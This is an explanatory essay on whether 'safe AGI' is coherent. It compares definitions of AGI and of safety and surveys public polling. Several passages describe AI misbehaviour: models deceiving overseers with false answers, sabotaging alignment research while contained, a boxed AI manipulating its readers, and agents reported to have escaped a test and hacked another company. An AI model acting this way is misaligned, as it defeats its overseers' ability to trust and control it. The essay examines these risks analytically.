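# Is "safe AGI" a coherent goal, and what do different audiences mean by it?

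## What do "safe", "general" and "coherent goal" mean?

"Safe AGI" is the aim of building an artificial general intelligence (AGI) without causing serious harm. An AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in its 2018 charter that it would "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". Critics call the aim confused, for different reasons. Some say that nobody has settled what AGI is. Others think that such a capable machine could not be safe, that no one could find out in time whether it was, or that every advance in capability undoes some of the work on safety. A reader can accept one of these objections and reject the others, so this section covers what "general" means, then what "safe" means, then what would make a goal coherent.

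### Definitions of AGI

John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for machines that would think, learn and reason as people do. Over the following decades, as Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, tell the story, researchers turned to "narrow AI", programs that each solve one type of problem. In 2002 Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss coined "artificial general intelligence" for the title of a book that would revive the older ambition. (Voss is describing his own part in events. Legg later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind.)

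In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel define AGI as software that can solve complex problems in many domains and that "controls itself autonomously", with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. They also expect it to learn from its surroundings and teachers, and to get better at new types of problem with practice.

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes Voss's own, plainer definition, under which a computer is an AGI if its "real time cognitive (not physical) abilities" are at least equal to those of a bright, well-educated person. The words "real time" matter because Voss and Jovanović require a system to learn as it goes along, and to adapt or unlearn what it already knows. A model that stops learning when its training ends does not qualify, however much it knows.

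OpenAI's charter compares output rather than minds. AGI there means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt at a measurable definition. It defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". Its test covers ten domains, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and vision. The domains are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

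These definitions lead to different conclusions about actual systems. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a total score of 57%, against 27% for GPT-4 from 2023. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 points out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the looser claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up under a definition based on task performance, but failed under definitions based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that the systems could replace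 workers.

| Definition | What counts | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks | Task performance | Passes |
| Pennachin and Goertzel | Breadth, self-direction, learning from experience | Passes on breadth, fails on learning |
| Voss | Human cognitive ability, with learning in real time | Fails on learning |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | No verdict without evidence about jobs |
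| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human cognitive abilities | Fails, at 57% |

The verdicts for the two older definitions are inferences from GPT-5's zero for storing new memories. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions in the 2026 exercise and did all the scoring alone, and calls it a demonstration rather than a validation. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5 and might do better on some rows, but the disagreement would remain because the rows measure different things. A system with no lasting memory could still outperform people at most paid work, which would make it an AGI under OpenAI's definition but not under the one from Hendrycks and colleagues. A system could also score 100% under the Hendrycks definition and be unable to do most jobs, because that definition leaves out physical skill and specialised professional know-how.

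Even the way of adding up the scores makes a difference. With a plain average, brilliance in mathematics can make up for having no memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the observation that in people an extreme deficit in one faculty usually impairs the whole person, and it varies an exponent, p, that controls how much a strength can offset a weakness. In the standard mathematics of such averages, setting p to 1 gives the ordinary mean, which for GPT-5 is 57%. As p falls to 0 the formula becomes a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, and a single zero then brings the total to zero. ("Coherence" in that title means evenness across abilities. It has nothing to do with the coherence of a goal.)

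Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, doesn't mind if people call Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in 2026, an AGI. But if AGI means that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, he writes, then it is "clearly not reached". Some people answer that models already have the raw intelligence and only need the right scaffolding, the surrounding software that turns a model into an agent. Todd thinks some of the gaps are in raw skill. And even if only the scaffolding is missing, AGI in this sense has not been reached until someone builds it.

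### General-purpose AI and superintelligence

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses "general" in a much weaker sense. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The definition doesn't compare the model with humans. The Act's preamble suggests that a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) is general enough if its developers trained it on a large amount of data in the usual way. Such a model is tiny by the standards of 2026. GPT-5 is a general-purpose model on any reading of the definition, whether or not it counts as AGI, and so are many far weaker systems that companies already sell.

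Superintelligence, at the other end, means a system far more capable than any human in nearly all domains. In a 2023 post, OpenAI described the first AGI as just "a point along the continuum of intelligence", with superintelligence further on. It also defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a standard already some way above a well-educated adult. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats the company's mission without defining AGI, and warns of a few companies controlling superintelligence.

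The distinction matters for safety because some of the best-known fears are about a machine that can outwit everybody. A system that only just reached 100% on the Hendrycks scale would have the core mental abilities of one educated adult, which are not usually enough to do that. But software is easy to copy. Voss and Jovanović, who are enthusiasts, ask the reader to imagine a million copies of a cancer expert working around the clock. A million copies of anyone could do things that no individual can, including harmful things, even if none of them were superintelligent.

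### The dispute over AGI as a goal

Some researchers think the lack of an agreed definition is reason enough to drop AGI as an aim. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that they believe the term makes worse. The central one is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they share a goal. They argue that this leads to bad science, because nobody can refute a claim about progress towards something undefined. People also mistake value judgements for technical ones. Money and prestige determine which goals researchers pursue, as when they chase top scores on popular tests that are poor measures of real use. Developers use a system's generality as a reason to put off deciding what it is for, which the paper calls "generality debt" (it counts eight different meanings of "generality"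 in machine learning). The people and disciplines that the technology affects have little say in these decisions.

According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only once it developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's charter contains no such profit threshold.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call "intelligence" a thick concept, meaning that the word is used both to describe behaviour and to express approval of it, as "healthy" is. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to decide what is worth being good at. They must choose whether paid work is the measure, whether the machine needs a body, and whether it has to think as people do or only get the same results, and more data about the machines cannot settle these choices. For example, the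 "coffee test" proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee, while other definitions ignore physical tasks.

A natural response is to write a better definition of AGI, as Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to do. They proposed "levels of AGI" and placed the language models of the time at the lowest level, "emerging". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out a better definition solving the problem, but they still recommend that the field pursue many specific goals and let more people choose them. They argue that a single grand goal crowds out the alternatives, and that the words "general" and "intelligence" will keep encouraging hype however carefully somebody defines them.

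This is a good argument against making AGI the one goal of a whole field, but it is weaker against a single laboratory that picks a definition, publishes it and sticks to it. It also doesn't apply to most safety research. As Aguilera Briones notes, research on how systems behave and what risks they carry can go ahead without the label, and an engineer can check whether a system deceives its operators without deciding whether it is an AGI. The label matters most where something depends on it, such as a contract, a regulation or a company's announcement that AGI has arrived.

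### What "safe" means in engineering

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and what counts as tolerable depends on the context and on what a society accepts at the time. Engineers can therefore call a bridge or a medicine safe even though some risk remains. In everyday speech, "safe" often means that nothing can go wrong, which is not true of any bridge or medicine.

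A claim that something is safe is incomplete until it specifies the acceptable level of risk, the use and the environment. In aviation, for example, an airliner's designers meet the acceptable level of risk by showing that any catastrophic failure condition is extremely improbable, which regulators read as roughly once in a billion flight hours. The approval also covers a stated use, with limits on weight and speed, and a stated environment, with limits on altitude and weather. The same aircraft, if it has no protection against ice, can be safe on a summer afternoon and unsafe in freezing cloud.

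The level of risk, the use and the environment are all hard to specify for AGI. Researchers propose very different risk thresholds. The use and the environment are harder still, because a general system is supposed to handle uses that nobody listed. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue, in Globaia's summary, that engineers have no defined job to test such a system against.

People also apply "safe" to different things. It can describe a system whose own behaviour carries an acceptable risk. It can also describe a deployment, since the same model might be harmless as a writing aid and dangerous with control of a power station. Applied to a project, it means something closer to "careful". In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first, and that phrase describes the builders rather than the machine. Finally, "safe"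 can describe an outcome for the world.

Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. Careful builders can make a dangerous machine by mistake, and a system that does exactly what its owner wants can still lead to a terrible outcome because of who the owner is. In its 2023 post, OpenAI warns that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm, as could a misaligned system (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend). Altman likewise treats safe systems as only part of the answer and writes that no AI laboratory "can ensure a good future alone".

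### Four tests of a coherent goal

A coherent goal must pass at least four tests: it must be consistent, specified, verifiable and jointly pursuable.

A goal is *consistent* if one thing can have all the properties it names. Suppose a club wants a raffle that ticket sales alone pay for, in which every player wins more than the ticket cost. Either property is easy to arrange alone, but no raffle can have both, because the prizes would add up to more than the ticket sales. Anyone who calls safe AGI inconsistent is claiming that it is impossible in the same way, and needs an equally strong argument.

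Whether "safe AGI" is a coherent goal can depend largely on how AGI is defined. Pennachin and Goertzel include self-control in their definition, which conflicts with the view that a safe system must always defer to its operators. Hendrycks and colleagues include planning in their list of ten abilities, but a system earns no points for acting on its own plans, so their definition avoids this conflict.

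A goal is *specified* only if people can tell success from failure. Suppose two neighbours who share a garden agree to make it nicer. A year later, one sees a wildflower meadow and the other sees weeds. Inspecting the garden more closely won't settle whether they succeeded, because they never agreed on what "nicer" meant. An underspecified goal can be repaired, unlike an inconsistent one, but the repaired version can leave out what people cared about. For example, one definition of AGI requires OpenAI's systems to reach $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check that, but a company might get there with a collection of narrow products, and a brilliant machine given away free would never count.

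A goal is *verifiable* here if people can establish before use that they have met it. Suppose a couple plan an outdoor wedding for a dry Saturday next June. The plan is consistent, because dry Saturdays exist, and specified, because everyone can tell rain from sunshine. But when the couple send the invitations, they can't know whether that Saturday will be dry. They can look up the odds in weather records and hire a tent, and plenty of sensible people go ahead because rain at a wedding is only a nuisance. The same uncertainty would be much harder to accept about a system whose failure nobody could undo. OpenAI's answer in 2023 was to release weaker versions first and learn from them, so that fewer situations would allow only "one shot to get it right". That helps to the extent that the weaker versions fail in the same ways as the stronger ones.

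A goal is *jointly pursuable* if work on one part of it does not defeat another part. Villagers might want their quiet beach to be both famous and unspoiled. This goal is consistent, because a beach can be both if the number of visitors is strictly limited. But the usual way to make a beach famous is to advertise it, which brings crowds that spoil it. The equivalent worry about AI is that research meant to make systems safer also makes them more capable, or that competition to build them leaves too little time for safety. In its 2023 post, OpenAI called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and said that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. In the next sentence, it asked for the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase. That is a sensible aim, but it requires measuring the two separately.

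## What do researchers mean by a safe AGI?

AI safety researchers disagree about what a safe AGI would be. Under one well-known definition, an AGI can be safe even if it has a 50% chance of causing a billion deaths. Under a much broader view, a hiring program that discriminates against women is also a safety problem. The definitions differ in which harms they include, how much risk they allow, and whether they require the system to be useful.

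### The fifty per cent bar

In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022), Nate Soares calls an AGI safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Soares, who posts as So8res, was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He took the threshold from MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *AGI Ruin* earlier that year that he would settle for a powerful AGI that could carry out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" and stay under that level of risk.

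A system exactly at the bar would carry far worse odds than any aviation regulator would tolerate. Its expected death toll, the average over many imaginary repetitions of the gamble, would be at least 0.5 × 1 billion, or 500 million, even if nobody died in the other half of cases. If the bad outcome killed everybody, the expected toll would be half the world's population, or 4.15 billion, based on the figure of 8.3 billion given by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, in its review of a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

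The bar is so low because that is where the two men think the technical difficulty lies. Yudkowsky expects an AGI built with present methods to kill everyone with a probability close to 1, so he thinks nearly all the work lies in reducing that probability at all. He would accept a 50% risk because it is a huge improvement over near-certain extinction, but accepting it would be irrational for anyone who puts the default risk at 1%.

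Soares compares the problem to finding a probabilistic circuit, one that uses randomness and gives the right answer only some of the time. If a circuit answers yes-or-no questions correctly 51% of the time, you can run it 10,000 times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 98% of the time. The hard part is therefore finding a circuit that beats a coin toss at all. Soares thinks that a team able to get a powerful AGI under the 50% line must likewise have solved most of the problem, and should then find it easy to cut the risk dramatically.

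The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't prove much. Majority voting works because the runs are independent and a wrong answer does no harm, whereas nobody gets 10,000 attempts at deploying a dangerous AGI. Soares's claim is about how hard the research is, not about deploying repeatedly. Even so, the second half of the risk might be as hard to remove as the first. Suppose the developers' 50% comes from doubt about a single assumption, such as that a model which behaves well in tests will behave well everywhere else. The system would then be either nearly harmless or lethal, depending on whether that assumption holds, and more work on anything else wouldn't change the odds.

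This bar also has odd results as a definition of safety. A system that was certain to kill 900 million people would count as safe, because it would have no chance of killing more than a billion. And because the bar counts only deaths, an AI that took permanent control of the world but spared everyone would also count as safe. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, treats whether AI would seize power and how many people would die if it did as separate questions.

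Soares doubts that anyone will prove much about such systems, and he doesn't ask for proof or certainty. He complains that people wrongly think MIRI's strategy depended on proofs.

### The "useless but safe" objection

A pocket calculator and a chess program are both well under the 50% bar, so Soares also requires a safe AGI to be powerful enough to end the period in which somebody else's AGI could destroy the world. He and Yudkowsky call an action that does this a "pivotal act". *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* gives the example of an aligned AI that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, so that nobody can build an unaligned one. The idea of a pivotal act had many critics when *AGI Ruin* appeared.

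Soares fears that without this condition, researchers could build something harmless, argue that it counts as an AGI, and declare success without solving the hard problem. If a team deployed an AGI under the 50% bar, his first guess would be that they had kept it too weak to be very useful.

This is one reason he prefers to say that he works on "alignment". He thinks the job is to make the long-term future go well, and that "safety" covers only part of it. He thinks the job will eventually require superintelligence, although he wants less research on capabilities for now. He also dislikes the word "safety" because many people who use it think no risk is ever worth taking. He points out that ordinary engineers don't treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else. He isn't confident that "alignment" will stay useful for much longer either, because its meaning is drifting as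 well.

A reader of the post raised the case of an AGI that is basically a simulated human. Such a system might be capable and no more likely to kill people than the person it copied, and its makers could have built it without learning how to give a machine good goals. A useful system that passed the bar would then be weaker evidence that the problem had been solved than Soares supposes.

Other critics reject the pivotal act itself. One commenter under Soares's post described safety as an ongoing process with many layers, including monitoring and careful deployment, and thought that having one AI settle the matter for everybody was a bad plan. Defenders compare the situation to a fire, where the fire brigade doesn't hold a vote while the building burns. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* observes that AI companies don't appear to be planning a pivotal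 act. It argues that without one, aligning one AGI wouldn't stop someone else from building an unaligned one, and it recommends worldwide regulation of hardware and data instead.

The dispute arises because Soares's definition combines a requirement for the machine, the 50% bar, with a requirement for the state of the world afterwards, the pivotal act. A perfectly harmless and helpful AGI would not meet this definition if it couldn't stop a rival laboratory's dangerous AGI.

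### Alignment without safety, and safety without alignment

Alignment is about what a system tries to do, while safety is about what actually happens. The two usually go together, but a system can have either one without the other.

Suppose engineers ask an AGI to design a fusion power station, and it sincerely does its best. The design works, but it also makes nuclear weapons much easier to build, a risk nobody had thought to ask about. The system tried to do exactly what its developers wanted, and the result could still be a catastrophe. An aligned system can also make mistakes, such as trying to build an aligned successor and giving it the wrong goals.

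The opposite case is an AGI with unknown and possibly hostile goals, running on a computer in a sealed container on the seabed. After a fixed time, its owners cut the power, haul up the container and burn it unopened. The system could do no harm, whatever its goals, but it would also do no good, and nobody would spend a fortune on it. Once people started reading its answers and acting on them, the container would no longer ensure safety, because a hostile system could manipulate its readers.

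Researchers in AI control look for a middle ground between the sealed container and full trust. They might let an unaligned system write only computer code, then have people and weaker, more trustworthy models check the code for hidden flaws. Sceptics doubt that a system under such restrictions could do enough to matter. In their view, most proposals for safety without alignment either fail or limit the machine so much that they amount to not building AGI. The same sceptics tend to worry less about alignment without safety, because the owners of a sincerely helpful AGI could ask it what they had overlooked. In the power station example, asking before construction would probably have revealed the problem.

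It is less clear whether "safety" covers deliberate misuse. If a murderer orders a perfectly obedient AGI to kill people, the deaths are not accidental. Some researchers exclude such cases from "safety", much as nuclear weapons safety specialists deal with accidental explosions, not authorised launches. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, recommend this distinction for AI in general. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its ability to withstand deliberate attack.

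Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference between safety and security with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that the receiver notices if noise has changed anything. But an enemy who alters the message can calculate a new checksum, so the sender and receiver need a secret key to stop her. Protection against accidents and protection against enemies call for different tools, which is a good reason to keep the terms apart in a laboratory. Usage is looser elsewhere, and Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 includes malicious use under safety.

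### Google DeepMind's working definition

A company trying to build AGI needs a definition of safety it can plan around. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, intends to build AGI that avoids "severe harm", meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity".

They deliberately leave the threshold for severe harm open and describe only the two ends of the scale. The permanent destruction of humanity counts, but a fatal crash in a self-driving car doesn't, because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes. Society, not Google DeepMind, should decide about everything in between, they write. That is an appropriate position for a company, but it leaves the goal underspecified. If an AI-assisted cyberattack closed one country's hospitals for a week, two people could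 accept this definition and still disagree about whether the AGI had been safe. The definition also excludes any harm that happens regularly, even if the total harm is large.

Shah and colleagues define "AGI" using a level from DeepMind's own "levels of AGI": a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Google's announcement of the paper (2025) used a lower standard, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the non-profit AI Now Institute, objected that AGI was too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the argument didn't depend on a strict definition and that the safeguards could apply under more than one definition. That is a reasonable defence of the safeguards, but it is less helpful for judging whether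 a finished AGI is safe, because evidence that would reassure people about a system of average human ability might not reassure them about an exceptional one.

Shah and colleagues sort the sources of harm partly by who, if anyone, intends it:

- *Misuse* is when a user tells the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker has it attack a power grid.
- *Misalignment* is when the system knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend. It might give answers that convince its human overseers and that it knows to be false.
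- *Mistakes* are harms that the system doesn't see coming. An AI agent running a power grid might not know that a line needs maintenance, overload it and cause a blackout.
- *Structural risks* come from many people, organisations and AI systems acting on one another, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because Shah and colleagues expect ordinary testing to deal with most of them and think they are much less likely to cause severe harm. It leaves out structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't supply alone. It also leaves the novel dangers of superintelligence for later work. So a company could carry out the whole plan and the arrival of AGI could still go badly. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the plan a research agenda and saying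 that governance is at least as important as the technical work.

Their defence against misalignment has two parts, which correspond to alignment and safety. The developers first try to train a model that pursues the intended goals. They also treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring it constantly, so that it can't do severe harm even if its goals are wrong.

Containment, the second line of defense, may be enough to make a system safe today but not enough for Google DeepMind's long-term plan, a limit that bears on Soares's complaint about useless systems. Google DeepMind expects to rely on AI to help align later and more powerful AI, a process that Shah and colleagues call bootstrapping. An aligned model will do this work as well as it can. Containment can stop a misaligned model from doing damage elsewhere, but the model might still sabotage the research,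 and people would struggle to check the work because it would be new.

### Safety as the reduction of any harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that researchers have defined the field too narrowly. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation, as well as on terrorism and AI that escapes human control. Because the definition applies to research projects, it doesn't establish when a given AGI is safe enough.

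The definition is broad, but it leaves out research that isn't mainly about reducing harm. Examples include research into whether an AI system has any rightful authority over people, into justice for those whom AI has already harmed, and into new uses of AI that would help people flourish.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that many safety researchers would agree with the Safety Conception if asked, and then behave as if something narrower were true. Their main target is the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field largely to catastrophic harm from future systems. They also reject the idea that the methods of safety engineering should define the field, because that would exclude philosophical work on why a capable agent might seek power, as well as proposals such as licences for large training runs. (One can agree with them about this and still use the engineers' definition of a safe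 product.)

They judge each conception by whether it explains what safety research has in common and whether it would help to reduce harm. They argue that the Catastrophic Conception explains the research poorly, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Some of the feared catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms. AI might permanently deprive people of political power by undermining democracy, for instance, and researchers already study how it distorts elections and public debate.

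As for reducing harm, a field devoted to future catastrophe automatically gives lower priority to everything else and leaves the relevant experts out of political discussions. It also rewards researchers for how they present their work. If two teams ran similar experiments on a present-day model, only the team that added an argument about future systems would get credit for safety research. Companies could also talk earnestly about safety while resisting effective regulation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend, among other things, that AI laboratories stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams.

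Deepak P., a computer scientist in Belfast, describes in *AI Safety* (2024) a harm that one could easily miss on a narrow reading of safety. An AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons that track her race or sex, and gives no explanation. The software has no bug in the usual sense and hasn't been hacked. To prove discrimination, she would need evidence from inside a system she can't inspect. Deepak P. worries that such products could be labeled "safe AI" because nobody can see what they do wrong. His point would also apply to the Safety Conception, since a field can include a harm in its definition and still fail to find it.

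Shah and colleagues make a good case for restriction when they explain why their plan deals only with severe harm. For most risks they favour "observe and mitigate", in which developers release a technology in stages, watch for problems and fix them, because rules that come too early can destroy benefits without preventing much harm. But this strategy doesn't work for harms from which humanity might not recover. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule this out by calculation, because if a test had proved them wrong, they couldn't have corrected the error.

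Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that their broad field would neglect catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophic risk would keep its priority if it reduced harm more than the alternatives did, though they suspect that it doesn't. This answer depends on people being able to compare them. An auditor can measure bias in a hiring program this year, but nobody has a record of past AGI catastrophes to check an estimate against. A field that ranked everything on one scale could easily undervalue the rare and terrible cases, so a separate budget for them would be a sensible precaution. That is an argument for separate plans and methods within the field, but it doesn't require anyone to reserve the word "safety" for catastrophe. Shah and colleagues don't ask for that, and they say that other risks are also important.

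The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. The AGI in the container on the seabed meets Google DeepMind's definition because it causes no severe harm, but Soares would call it irrelevant. A useful AGI with a 40% chance of killing two billion people, or 800 million expected deaths, could pass Soares's test but would fail any reasonable reading of Google DeepMind's definition.

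| Definition | What harm counts | How much is tolerated | Must the system be useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| So8res (Soares) | More than a billion deaths | Up to a 50% chance | Yes, enough for a pivotal act |
| Lin and colleagues | Unintended harm to people, institutions or the environment | No figure | No |
| Shah and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | Incidents that significantly harm humanity | No figure; society decides what is severe | Not by definition, but the plan depends on it |
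| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Any harm from developing or deploying AI | Not stated, because the definition is of a research field | No |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (engineering) | Any harm, weighted by likelihood and severity | Whatever is tolerable in the context | No |

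## What do the public, companies and governments take "safe AGI" to mean?

Few people outside the field have read these definitions. They come across "safe AGI", or something like it, in a company's mission statement or a politician's speech, and decide for themselves what it means. No published survey appears to have asked the public what the phrase means, so we can only infer the public's understanding from what people say about AI in general. The closest survey is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which asked American adults about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, believes it was the first large public survey about the kind of system often called AGI or superintelligence.

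### Why people call AI unsafe

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) is based on 10,890 online interviews with Americans between April and August 2025, with results adjusted to match the country's registered voters. Only 19% said they generally trusted AI technology to be safe, while 65% did not and 16% were unsure. Fewer than 1% trusted it completely. Democrats, Republicans and independents gave nearly the same answers. Distrust was higher among women (70%) than men (61%).

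Civiqs also asked an open-ended question, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?", and received 4,565 answers. An AI system helped sort them into eleven groups, and Civiqs staff reviewed the results. Each answer counted once, under the concern the person expressed most strongly.

| Main reason for calling AI unsafe | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Misinformation, mistakes and false output | 21% |
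| Malicious use by bad actors | 14% |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% |
| Job losses and other social or economic effects | 9% |
| Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud | 8% |
| AI becoming autonomous | 8% |
| Privacy and data security | 7% |
| Biased programming and output | 7% |
| Environmental impact | 2% |
| Cheating and other effects on education | 1% |

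Most of these complaints are about products that people can already use. For example, a chatbot invents a source, or a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a convincing email. Fears of a machine escaping human control made up 8%, and many of the people who expressed them mentioned *The Terminator*.

Shah and colleagues' plan for Google DeepMind deals with misuse and misalignment. Malicious use, deepfakes and autonomous AI together account for 30% of the answers, and many of the answers about malicious use and deepfakes concern scams and fakes that would fall well short of the plan's "severe harm". A company could therefore carry out the whole plan without addressing the main worry of at least seven in ten of these people. The 12% who complained about a lack of control and regulation called for stronger testing and oversight, and one asked who was monitoring the experts who write the software.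 For people like that, safety partly means that someone other than a system's developers has checked it.

The exact ranking is somewhat uncertain. Civiqs left out people who said that AI was not unsafe or who seemed confused by the question, so the shares describe only people who had a complaint. Each answer counts toward only one group, which hides second and third worries. The groups also overlap. An answer about bad actors spreading false information went under malicious use, while one saying that false information was too easy to spread went under misinformation. Civiqs finished its interviews a year before OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, so fears of autonomous machines may be more common now.

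### What people take "AI" to be

People's answers about whether AI is safe depend on what they have in mind. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots came first, at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%, images and videos at 7%, and generative AI and large language models (the technology behind chatbots) at 6%. Pew published every category that reached 3%, and AGI was not among them.

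People's own definitions of AI are similarly modest. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), members of the US public defined AI with nouns such as "computer", "machine" and "program", and verbs such as "learning", "answering" and "creating". Younger people and those who knew less about AI tended to call it "smart" or "intelligent", while older people and those who knew more tended to prefer "artificial" and "fast". The same participants named 86 different fears.

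Because AI keeps changing, old and new polls can be about different technology. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists a 2017 Morning Consult poll of 2,200 people, in which 41% said that AI was safe and 37% that it was unsafe. The corresponding figures in the Civiqs survey were 19% and 65%. Trust may well have fallen sharply between the two polls, but the companies asked different questions, and ChatGPT had not been released in 2017.

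Pollsters can reduce the confusion by defining the term, but the definition then influences the answers. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) defined AI as "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do", such as creating text and images and making decisions. A respondent who hears this will probably think of office software. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the survey that the polling firm Bryson Gillette carried out for the Future of Life Institute, described something much closer to AGI. It defined "Expert-level AI" as systems that pursue complicated goals on their own and match skilled professionals at many kinds of work. Its examples include treating patients, running a company's strategy for several years, and learning entirely new skills. "Superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive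 tasks and can improve itself.

The form of the question affects the results at least as much as the definition does. Several polls have asked Americans about AI escaping control or ending humanity, and the results range from 8% to about 80%. The last three rows of the table come from polls in the autumn of 2026. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The other two are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

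| What people had to do | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Give their own main reason for calling AI unsafe | Civiqs, 2025 | 8% wrote about autonomous AI |
| Say whether they were concerned that AI could end the human race | YouGov, March 2025, cited by the Future of Life Institute | 37% |
| Rate the risk of human extinction from AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 33% chose "high risk" |
| Say how concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |
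| Say how important it was for the government to keep AI under human control | AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | About 80% chose "extremely" or "very" |

Some of the spread must come from the alarming news of 2026, but the first two rows are both from 2025 and differ by 29 percentage points. Few people bring up extinction on their own, but many more say it concerns them once a pollster mentions it, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give. Keeping AI under human control is even easier to endorse, because it sounds sensible even to people who expect no catastrophe.

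People worry about both jobs and killer machines. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers mattered to about as many people as human control did. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the pollsters that his greatest worry was losing his job to a self-driving truck, but he also brought up *The Terminator*. When asked to choose in a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it.

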